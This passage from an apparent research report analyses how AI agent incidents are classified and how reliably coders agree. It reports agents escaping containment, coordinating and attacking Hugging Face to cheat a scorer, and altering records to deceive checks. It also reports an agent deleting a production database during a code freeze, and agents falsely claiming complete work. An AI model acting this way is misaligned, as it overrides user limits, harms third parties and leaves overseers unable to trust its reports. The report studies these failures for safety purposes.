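But the checks that would have prevented the harm required much less effort. Anthropic acknowledged in July that validating internet access before the tests, or monitoring the logs in real time, would have helped. As with Uber's unwatched videos, Anthropic had a practical form of oversight available and did not use it. The strict definition might still apply to training, if graders rewarded biased reasoning because they could not inspect enough of it, but the evidence doesn't show that this happened.

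### What training rewarded, and whether the belief was reasonable

Anthropic found no single root cause, even though it had its training data as well as the transcripts. Its classifiers flagged milder forms of biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes for recent models. The rate did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not consistently rewarding this reasoning.

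Anthropic identified one probable contributing factor, which was the omission of certain exercises from the final Mythos 5's training. These exercises make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting that it has failed. Anthropic had left out early versions partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and it now considers this a mistake. It compared the released model with a version that shared the first part of its training but then received a broader set of such exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. This is good evidence that the exercises reduce the problem, but it doesn't show what caused it.

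That comparison required training a second version of the model, so no transcript could have supplied it. The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models and catalogues agent incidents, wants investigators to be able to rerun the models involved and scan their training data. Ideally, developers would also remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. Anthropic has so far assessed its own models, but it has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents.

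The July and September posts agree on most of the facts that bear on whether the belief in a simulation was reasonable. The prompt said there was no internet access, hacking exercises often include realistic details, and Mythos 5 had to go to great lengths to publish its package. Even the July post, which defended the belief, remarked that a human participant would probably have realized from the effort required that this was no longer just an exercise.

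Whether an agent's error was excusable depends on how far the agent may rely on its operator's word and how much checking it owes to people it might harm, and a transcript can't establish either standard. Anthropic's researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. Classifying an incident under the 2016 categories doesn't require settling these questions, since a system can suffer from distributional shift whether or not its error was excusable. The questions matter more for dividing blame between the model and the people who set up the test.

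### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

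Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are like this. The agents looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to the labels, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, but the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

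The instructions specified which weakness an agent could use, and agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, so false beliefs about the target explain little of this case. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only a few considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

Hugging Face concluded that the intrusion was, from the agent's point of view, "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". The security company ZeroPath quotes this passage and treats the incident as reward hacking. The transcripts support Hugging Face's account of the motive. Strictly, however, reward hacking requires an action that scored well, and the attack added nothing to the agents' scores. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they did not submit those answers because they expected the scorer to check their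 methods. OpenAI was not running such a check, so they could have got full marks by submitting them.

A benchmark score is also different from a training reward, so connecting the two would require evidence that training had rewarded similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues did not look for this evidence because their agreement with OpenAI excluded training causes. OpenAI's investigation found that the models became more likely to probe their environment for weaknesses as training went on, which suggests that training was reinforcing this behaviour.

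Other commentators emphasise loss of control. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), places both companies' incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents recent incidents as evidence that people are losing control of AI agents. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the three investigators, includes the remark that this might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get".

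The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the idea of a "rogue" agent. He argues that systems built for ExploitGym are designed to get around internet restrictions and hack servers, and blames OpenAI's sloppiness. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos, similarly treats both companies' incidents mainly as failures of containment. Containment clearly did fail, but Newport's argument about the agents' purpose is hard to reconcile with the finding that they recognised the attack as out of scope.

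The cheating and loss-of-control readings are compatible, because the first concerns why the agents attacked and the second whether OpenAI could keep them within limits. IST also thinks the agents were focused on completing their tasks, or appearing to complete them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and says the models circumvented its controls, which is consistent with both readings. The remaining disagreement is about severity. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI could still identify the main model and control access to it, and that a model nobody could locate or shut off would be a more serious loss of control.

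IST published its classification on 6 August, before Wijk and colleagues reported their findings and Anthropic withdrew its July reading. IST's main label for the Claude incidents, "unauthorized resource acquisition", still fits after that withdrawal because it describes what the models did. IST also applied "goal misgeneralization" to OpenAI's agents. The term usually means that a system learned a goal in training that causes unintended behavior in new situations. A description of the attack cannot establish what the agents learned in training.

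At least 96 of the transcripts contained records that agents had altered, apparently as small tests of ways to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no subtler alterations but could not rule them out. Agents often reasoned about evading automated checks but rarely about hiding from people. The investigators also had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

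### Which ambiguities better evidence would remove

A useful test is whether two careful coders would still disagree if the developers published everything they had. On some questions they would not. For example, the purpose of the Replit agent's command is unknown because nobody has published the reasoning that preceded it, whereas the purpose of Mythos 5's upload is clear from its reasoning. What training rewarded is also a question of evidence, but it is much more expensive to answer because it may require retraining a model, and the answer may involve several causes.

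Other disagreements would remain even with full disclosure. The 2016 definitions don't specify whether a prompt can be the objective, so coders could disagree about whether Mythos 5's damage was strictly a side effect. The definitions also leave unclear whether an attempt to fool a scorer counts as reward hacking when it earns nothing, or when the agent expects a check that doesn't exist. Coders can resolve these disagreements only by agreeing on a rule before they start.

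## How often coders agree when they classify incidents

Coders can read the same transcripts and choose different categories, so the reliability of the five problems as a classification scheme needs to be measured. A search found no studies in which independent coders applied them to agent incidents. The closest studies sorted AI incidents, attacks on agents or grading errors into other categories and calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Their results range from about zero to 1.00. That range depends more on what the coders had to decide and which disagreements the calculation left out than on how careful the coders were, which probably explains little of it.

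### What the figures leave out

*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 papers, security advisories and other sources on malicious attacks against AI agents. Two coders independently listed the attacks in these sources and assigned each to one of eight classes by the mechanism that made it work. They chose the same class 79% of the time (kappa = 0.75).

That figure covers only the 159 attacks that both coders had listed and classified. One coder found 280 attacks and the other 251, but only 164 of the 367 distinct attacks appeared on both lists. The coders therefore found the same attack and put it in the same class in about 125 of 367 cases, or roughly a third. This lower figure probably understates agreement a little, because one coder may have recorded two attacks where the other recorded one. But Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that their kappa doesn't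 measure agreement about which attacks there were to classify.

The coders agreed much less about defences. When they recorded which part of a system each safeguard acts on, they matched only 41% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37. If a filter checks a tool's output before the model reads it, for example, one coder might say it acts on the tool and another that it acts on the model's input.

Language models also disagree about which incidents belong in a collection. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) had models screen 363 candidate incidents and assign the genuine agent failures to one of four layers: the individual agent, interactions among agents, human oversight, and operations. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with itself across two differently worded prompts with a kappa of 0.83, which mainly shows that rewording the prompt changed few of its answers. When a model from another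 company used one of the same prompts, kappa fell to 0.643, and most of the 32 disagreements were about whether a candidate involved an agent. Telukunta then resolved the disagreements, and the collection grew from 50 incidents to 62.

Researchers can agree on which incidents to include and still miss many of them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, collected 695 incidents from two public databases. On a sample of 50 candidates, two of the researchers agreed well about which to include (kappa 0.85). The team then checked 280 of the 2,775 records that its search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that it had missed about 230 in all. However, all 23 fitted the team's existing categories.

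In the Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues merged multiple reports of the same event, which reduced 602 candidates to 487 records. They cite as a precedent NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which also merges such reports and warns that its reports cannot show how often such events happen.

Kumar and colleagues report no kappa because their second reviewer could see the first curator's labels while checking them. Instead, they flagged 113 records in which the AI's causal role was debatable, for example because it was unclear whether the agent had acted or a person had acted on its output. They found real harm in 33% of the records in which the agent acted. When they left out the debatable records, the share was 32%, and when they reassigned those records in the most extreme ways, it ranged from 27% to 42%. This range may be more helpful than a kappa to someone who wants to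 use the counts, because it shows how much the disputed labels could change the result.

Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one category dominates. Truong-Le and colleagues' coders agreed on whether a source had an empirical component for about 99% of sources, but kappa was close to zero because the answer hardly ever varied.

Strict coding under the five problems would probably have the same difficulty. For the Replit deletion, the strict verdict on every problem was "not shown". Two coders who gave that verdict for nearly every incident in a public database would almost always agree, but their kappa could still be near zero.

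### What raises agreement

Coders agree most when a category describes something they can see in the record. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 errors by AI judges into seven root causes. The judges are models that grade whether an agent has completed a task on a phone. The raters agreed on 29 of the 30 errors, for a kappa of 0.957, and the remaining error plausibly fitted two categories. The paper attributes this agreement to categories that refer to concrete, observable behaviour. The raters also had the agent's instructions, a record of its actions, the judges' reasoning and the correct outcome, which is far more than a coder usually has for a commercial incident.

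Wang and colleagues took a similar approach to messier material. They defined 12 ways in which interaction between a person and an agent can break down, and based each on evidence in the source reports instead of guesses about intentions. They wrote criteria for telling neighbouring categories apart and went through more than 16 rounds of revision. When two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the categories.

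Wang and colleagues use the PocketOS deletion to illustrate "no timely intervention", because the agent deleted the database in about nine seconds. A coder can confirm the timing from a log, but can't use the log to confirm what the agent believed or how it was trained, which is what separates side effects from distributional shift.

Training the coders on shared examples helps too. Al Hasan and Biswas had two annotators work through 100 GitHub issues together before labelling any alone. The annotators then labelled sets of 30 and 39 issues, and their kappas against the first author's labels were 0.93 and 1.00. These high scores measure how well the annotators had learned the first author's reading of the categories. A team with only the written definitions might not do as well.

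Coders agree less on categories that depend on causes or intentions. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children and had two people independently code a random sample of 150. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure behind it. By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. Agreement was lowest on distinctions such as improper versus malicious use, which depends partly on what the user meant to do.

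Jiao and colleagues allowed one primary failure per incident and had coders break ties by choosing the mechanism closest to the harm. This rule should help coders agree, but it can leave room for argument. In one of their examples, an AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues recorded the detector's unreliability as the primary failure and the lack of human confirmation as a contributing one. But the confirmation was missing between the detector's mistake and the armed response, so another coder could reasonably argue that this failure was closer to the harm.

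Telukunta and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule, assigning each incident to the earliest layer that could have stopped the failure if it had worked properly. Under this rule, the individual agent's layer is primary in 84% of the 62 incidents, and human oversight is primary in only two. When secondary labels are included, 82% of incidents involve more than one layer and 69% involve human oversight. The researchers had expected more incidents to belong primarily to the other layers, and they acknowledge that the rule pushes incidents towards the first layer.

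In Telukunta and colleagues' study, the two models usually gave quite different lists of secondary labels. The average overlap was 0.173, calculated for each incident as the number of secondary labels both models assigned divided by the number at least one assigned. The finding that most failures involve several layers is plausible, but the exact percentages depend on labels that a second model seldom reproduced.

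### Two coders who agree on everything except the label

Requiring coders to choose only one category per incident can by itself reduce their agreement. In an invented example, two coders use the loose reading to classify 20 agent incidents under the five problems. They agree on what happened in each incident and which categories fit, but their database accepts only one category per incident. The first coder chooses the category that best describes what the agent did, and the second chooses the one that suggests the most useful repair.

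| Incidents | Categories that both coders think fit | First coder's choice | Second coder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |
| 9 | Side effects, scalable oversight | Side effects | Scalable oversight |
| 6 | Side effects, distributional shift | Side effects | Distributional shift |

The coders choose the same label for five of the 20 incidents, an observed agreement of 0.25. Reward hacking is the only label that both use, and each uses it for a quarter of the incidents, so chance agreement is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. Kappa is therefore (0.25 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) = 0.20. If the database had let the coders enter every category that fits, they would have given identical answers, and their pooled kappa would have been 1.

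A supervisor who saw only the kappa of 0.20 might ask the coders to reread the incidents more carefully, which would change nothing. Having both coders follow the same rule would raise kappa to 1, but the supervisor would have to choose the rule. Side effects account for 15 of the 20 incidents under the first coder's rule and none under the second's. The two rules would therefore give opposite impressions of how often agents cause side effects, even though the coders would agree perfectly under either one.

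Accident investigators can name more than one cause. For the Tesla crash in Williston, the NTSB named the truck driver, the Tesla driver and Autopilot's design. Wang and colleagues, who allow several categories per incident, use the same crash as an example of unhealthy dependency on an agent. That label is close to the NTSB's finding of overreliance on automation, but a database that stored only that label would omit the truck driver's role.

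### Agreement on a convention

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines six classes of failure in systems built on language models. An engineer who had seen only the definitions and the incident descriptions classified 20 incidents and gave every one the same label as Bajaj, for a kappa of 1.00. The two had not discussed the labels or trained on shared examples, so their agreement is good evidence that the definitions are clear.

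This agreement is weaker evidence that the labels identify causes. The engineer marked four of the 20 incidents as ambiguous. In two of them, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and both coders classified these incidents by their legal consequences, although the mechanism fit a different class. In the other two, the coders went by what seemed to be the main or stated cause. For example, they attributed a Waymo car's error to a gap in the company's tests because that was the cause given in the incident description. If both coders had classified the legal cases by mechanism, kappa would still have been 1.00, but the class counts would have changed.

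The sample is also small. If the coders' true rate of disagreement were 14%, they would still agree on all 20 incidents about one time in 20. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a paper Bajaj cites, so the two may have approached such failures in similar ways before the exercise.

Coders can agree because they share a source as well as because they share a convention. Wang and colleagues use the December 2025 outage to illustrate an agent that overextends its authority, and say that Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a required sign-off by two people. Amazon disputes that account. Two coders who relied on the same press report would probably choose the same label even if the report was wrong, since a second coder can catch a misreading of the report but not an error in it.

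Votes among language models have similar limits. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents, most of them from databases of software vulnerabilities. Each model independently assigned each incident to one of 20 security risks or marked it as out of scope. Lambros and Wilson treated unanimous votes as the most reliable and three-way splits as the least.

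They then compared the models' labels with human judgements. The models were right 93% of the time when they labelled an incident as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. They were right only 13% of the time for weaknesses in vector databases, which systems use to find relevant documents, because they confused these incidents with related problems such as poisoned data. Models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes, in which case a second or third vote adds less than it seems to.

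Some of the disagreements had no correct answer. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three of the 20 categories, since it is misleading, someone made it as a weapon, and it uses video to get past a safety filter. Lambros and Wilson attribute this to the categories themselves, because human reviewers also found such cases hard to separate. The result most relevant to agents is discouraging. On 46 agent incidents that another group had collected and labelled, their classification reproduced only 26% of the labels. (Their headline kappa of 0.20 compares experts' ranking of the risks with a ranking based on incidents, so it doesn't measure agreement between coders.)

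### Several taxonomies in one database

The AI Incident Database accommodates such disputes by allowing more than one classification scheme. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, it lets different groups add their own taxonomies and collects reports from many publications rather than offering one canonical account of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) traces this policy to the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

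The taxonomies also classify different things. One from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, classifies harm, such as financial loss or injury. The taxonomy by Pittaras and McGregor covers a system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. A coder could enter the lost records at Replit under the first and leave the cause open under the second without contradiction. Sidhu and colleagues argue that having different taxonomies can be useful, whereas conflicting legal definitions of an incident cause trouble because they determine who has to report what.

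The drawback is that many incidents have no labels. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, counted more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels from the harm taxonomy and 188 from Pittaras and McGregor's. In 2026, Sidhu and colleagues reported that no taxonomy yet covered the whole database. A tally of causes from the database therefore describes only the incidents that annotators have labelled so far, which may not be typical of the rest.

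Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the database, consider uncertainty about causes unavoidable when the evidence comes from public reporting. Pittaras and McGregor's "known" and "potential" markers are one way to record that uncertainty. Annotators use "known" when they are nearly certain that a label applies and "potential" when they think it more likely than not. They also link each label to the passages that support it and can explain their reasoning in a comment.

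These markers would help with the five problems. If one coder marks distributional shift as "known" for the PocketOS deletion and another marks it as "potential", they agree that it is a plausible cause but disagree about how strong the evidence is. If they could only answer yes or no, they might appear to disagree completely. A reader could also check the linked passages to see whether the first coder had found a fact that the second had missed.

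However, one feature of Pittaras and McGregor's method could inflate agreement. When a report gives little detail about the technology, annotators infer likely causes from the labels colleagues gave to earlier incidents involving similar systems. This is sensible, but if an early guess was wrong, later annotators may repeat it, and the repeated labels would look like a pattern in the incidents.

### METR's two scales

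METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases on two scales instead of sorting them by cause. In each case, an agent took steps clearly against a user's intention. The overreach scale measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and the deception scale covers what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same action would have been for a person, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

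In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent showed some of both. In five, it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

Two scales suit incidents like Replit's better than a single list. A coder could score the deletion for overreach and the false test report for deception, without deciding which mattered more or fitting a false statement under a heading meant for something else. Ordered tiers also allow a fairer measure of agreement, because a weighted version of kappa counts a disagreement between neighbouring tiers as smaller than one between the top and the bottom.

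The word "knowingly" raises a familiar difficulty, though, because coders need evidence of what the PocketOS agent believed to judge how far it knowingly overreached. Wang and colleagues avoided such judgements by leaving intentions out of their criteria. METR often has better evidence because 18 of its incidents come from its own evaluations, but it notes that public descriptions of the others can be too brief to grade easily.

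Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's published assessment of Opus 4.7, so the grader was probably scoring its own behaviour in those cases. Comparing its scores with human scores for the same incidents would show whether it was lenient.

Even perfectly reliable scores would not show what caused an incident. One agent might exceed its permissions because training rewarded it for finishing tasks regardless of how it did so, and another because it had practised in simulations where its actions could not cause harm. Both could receive the same score for overreach, although their developers would need to fix different things.

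## Rebuilding reported incidents to test their causes

One way to test what caused an incident is to rebuild the situation, remove the suspected cause and see whether agents still do the damage. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this for 96 reported incidents, including the Replit deletion. (They are a different team from Wang, Zhu and colleagues, who studied breakdowns between people and agents.) Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses language models to collect reports and build the experiments.

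### From a report to an experiment

ROGUE-AI treats an incident report as a causal claim with five parts. In an environment *E* that contains a hazard *H*, an agent with a task *T* takes an action *a*\*, which causes a harm *h*. The hazard is the feature of the environment reported to have caused the harm. If the claim is true, agents should cause the harm more often when the hazard is present than when it is absent.

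To test the claim, a model builds two offline versions of the environment. The incident condition contains the hazard, and the matched control differs only in lacking it. Each model under test works in both versions several times. After each session, a program inspects the files, database rows or sent messages to determine whether the harm occurred, and ignores what the agent says about it. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

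τ(M) = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(not H))

The "do" means that the experimenter sets the hazard instead of observing it. The share of sessions with harm in each condition estimates the probability of harm in that condition, and the report is correct for that model if τ is greater than zero. With only a few sessions, these shares can differ by chance, so Wang and colleagues apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the hazard made no difference. They call a claim "supported" if the gap is statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and "suggestive" if some harm occurred in the incident condition but the gap was not significant.

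Before the real runs, a scripted reckless agent must be able to cause the harm in the incident condition but not in the control. A model from another vendor also checks that ordinary work on the task would lead an agent to the hazard. The builder may fill gaps in the report with neutral details, but may not add rules, hints or pressure that the report doesn't mention.

The check with the reckless agent makes a low harm rate in the control easy to misread. If even a reckless agent does no harm there, a careful one is unlikely to, so a rate near zero mostly confirms that the builder made the control properly. The harm rate when the hazard is present is more informative. The comparison also doesn't measure how much the hazard mattered relative to the agent's decision. Nearly every link in the PocketOS deletion was necessary for the harm, so an experiment of this kind could confirm the token,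 the missing confirmation step and the agent's choice each as a cause.

### The Replit rebuild

The rebuilt version of the Replit incident differs from the public accounts in some important ways:

| Part of the claim | In the rebuild | In the public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a broken search for executives in a demo app | Build an app; the exact prompt before the deletion is unknown |
| Environment | A code repository under a code freeze | The same, after days of work with one user |
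| Hazard | Tests that use the production database | One database for development and production |
| Action | Running the tests | Running "npm run db:push", according to the agent |
| Harm | Loss of 1,206 records on executives | Loss of those records and of more than 1,190 on companies |

According to a file in the repository, the tests and the live site share a database, and the test setup recreates the table of executives. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes the live records. In the matched control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

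Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, so the estimated effect across all models is about 0.5. The models differed a great deal, though, and GPT-5.6-luna's estimated effect is zero because it deleted nothing in its six main sessions or in 60 repeats. GPT-5.6-sol deleted nothing in three sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three, so most of the deletions presumably came from the other two, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside the coding products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell, both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither deleted anything.

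The rebuild is good evidence that a shared database is dangerous when routine work resets its tables. It is weaker evidence about what happened to Lemkin's data, because the rebuilt agent ran tests, while the original reportedly pushed a new structure to the database. The rebuilt agent's error was more excusable, since a developer might not think of running tests as a change during a freeze, but pushing a new structure is plainly a change. The rebuilt agent's sessions also lasted at most a few dozen steps, so they can't show whether 100 hours of work with one user contributed to the original error.

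### Checking the reports and labelling them

ROGUE-AI's search agents found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's postmortem, a security advisory or the victim's own account. It confirmed 168 records and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model name. Two records, including one about the supposed deletion of a Swedish television season, conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

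Three in ten records therefore needed a correction, which should worry anyone who classifies incidents from news stories. A confirmed record may still be wrong, because if the best source is the victim's account, the check shows only that the record matches that account.

Two models from different vendors, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then labelled each incident on six dimensions, including its root cause. When a report named several causes, they had to choose the one closest to the agent's decision. For example, if an agent deleted the wrong database, the root cause is "wrong target" even if the agent's task was unclear. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.65 for whether an agent's decision caused the harm to 0.88 for what kind of attacker was involved, if any. The models disagreed about at least one label for 134 incidents, and a third model, GPT-5.6-luna,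 settled most of these disputes.

One of the researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the final root cause in every case. This is a fairly easy test if the reader can see the label, since several labels may seem reasonable once proposed. In a harder test, GPT-5.6-luna relabelled the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm without seeing the existing labels. It chose the same root cause for 55 of them, or 76% (kappa 0.70). It agreed on whether there was an attacker in 66 of the 72, but kappa was slightly lower (0.68) because most of these incidents had no attacker, which made chance agreement high. Since GPT-5.6-luna had also helped to settle the original labels, an outside coder might have matched fewer of them.

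Wang and colleagues don't state which root cause they gave the Replit deletion. It was probably "instruction disregard", because their annotation guide defines that as violating an explicit constraint "such as a code freeze". The description of Incident 1152 in the AI Incident Database, which they cite, also emphasises the repeated instructions not to make changes and doesn't mention the shared database.

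If that is the label, it doesn't match the hazard the experiment tested. The code freeze applied in both the incident condition and the matched control, and only the database differed. The mismatch follows from the labelling rule, because a decision to break the freeze is closer to the agent than the database setup is. Tom's Hardware had reported both possible causes, and Masad promised a separate remedy for each. The experiment supports separating the databases, but it can't confirm that disregard for instructions was the root cause.

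### How often the harm recurred

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of the 96 incidents and ran five models three times in each condition. Depending on the model, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions and in at most 1% of control sessions.

They also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the 108 replications, but this counts every harm that some model could be made to repeat, and current models readily repeat far fewer. The five current models caused harm at least once in 57 replications, and only 32 claims met the standard for "supported". The researchers then investigated the 51 replications in which no harm had occurred. Older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 of these without any changes, and another 16 produced it after changes such as allowing more steps or restoring a detail of the product.

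Differences between individual replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while root causes explained 18% and models 2%. These shares probably overlap, since each replication also has a root cause, but they indicate that the root cause alone is a poor guide to whether an incident will happen again. For instance, GPT-5.6-luna ran a cleanup script that reached the user's home directory in all 30 sessions, but never sent the wrong amount of money from a wallet by confusing units in 60 sessions. Both errors fit the study's definition of "wrong target". The five problems of 2016 are broader than these root causes, so there is little reason to expect them to predict recurrence any better.

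ROGUE-AI also rebuilt the beginning of the Hugging Face incident. Seventy copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in separate containers, and 35 of them could not finish because another agent had their decryption key. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 posted requests for their key. When the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of the 70 agents posted. So a visible channel was enough for some agents with impossible tasks to start coordinating. The rebuild left out the attack, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

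### Why agents took the harmful step

A matched control can show that the hazard matters but not why the agent ran into it. To investigate this, Wang and colleagues took the replications in which each model most often caused harm and changed one element at a time:

| Change to the incident condition | Sessions with harm, range across models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
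| A note stating the relevant fact but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| A note of the same length as the neutral one, stating the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| The user's rule, repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A safe way to finish the task, named in the task | 17% to 60% |

In the Replit rebuild, the note naming the hazard and its consequence warned that the tests drop the production database. Such notes worked much better than repeating the rule, which suggests that agents often failed to connect the rule with the step they were about to take. The percentages don't describe agents in general, because the researchers deliberately chose situations in which these models usually failed. Some changes applied to only some replications, since not all of them had a rule to repeat.

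In a finer experiment, the researchers stopped each of 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, first with no change and then with one edit at a time. They counted an edit as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note did not. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions. In 94 of these, the task had asked for the harmful step, the agent had never seen the hazard, or both.

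Of the 118 sessions with a known cause, 62 had more than one. This is some of the best evidence against allowing only one cause per incident, because it comes from changing the situation rather than from coders' indecision. But a session with two causes didn't necessarily have two separate faults. If an agent stops both when the researcher removes a request and when the researcher adds a warning, the two edits may be making it reconsider the same mistake.

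In another 42 sessions, no edit halved the harm, and the agent usually took the step even with a warning directly in front of it. Most of these sessions involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### How often agents misreport what they did

A program recorded what happened in each session, so Wang and colleagues could also check the agents' accounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 (37%). These figures don't measure concealment, because an agent that never noticed the damage would also omit it.

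Agents also misreport ordinary work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files small enough to read in full. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of the final reports on these incomplete reviews, 52.8% falsely claimed complete coverage and 27.5% didn't mention the gap.

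The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Nothing in the prompts encouraged the agents to lie. A claim counted as false if the agent's report contradicted its own record of what it had read, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

The rate is lower in everyday use but still high. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents and found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The closest figure from Smyth and colleagues' experiment is 55%, the share of all runs, complete or not, that ended in a misleading report. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users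 challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success, for example by saying that a fix worked when its records didn't show that it had.

Agents misstating their own actions made up 10.3% of the failures that users reported in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions. Both figures are shares of known problems, so they don't show how often a given report is false, and users can complain only about the false statements they notice. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake of doubting a true report. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* warns that an agent may seem to have skipped a task because it acted outside the chat log.

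The studies mostly found agents making their work sound better than it was, so these rates can't be used to correct for an agent that exaggerates the damage, as Replit's did.

### The root causes beside the five problems

ROGUE-AI's root causes describe how an agent's action led to harm, while the 2016 problems concern faults in design and training. The table gives the number of incidents with each root cause among the 199 that were eligible for replication, along with the closest of the five problems on a loose reading:

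| Root cause | Incidents | Closest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction: the agent obeyed text from a web page, email or similar source | 82 | None |
| Unchecked authority: it took a drastic step that a human process would have checked or limited | 27 | Side effects or scalable oversight |
| Goal overreach: it left its scope, tampered with tests or escaped a sandbox | 27 | Side effects or reward hacking |
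| Wrong target: it acted on the wrong database, path, recipient or amount | 25 | Side effects or distributional shift |
| Untrusted component: a tool or package was malicious or changed after approval | 21 | None |
| Instruction disregard: it broke an explicit rule | 8 | None, unless the broken rule also fits another problem |
| Fabrication: it stated something false that someone relied on | 6 | Reward hacking, if the falsehood earned reward |
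| Failure escalation: its recovery from an error caused the harm | 2 | Side effects or safe exploration |
| Manipulation: someone persuaded or pressured it | 1 | None |

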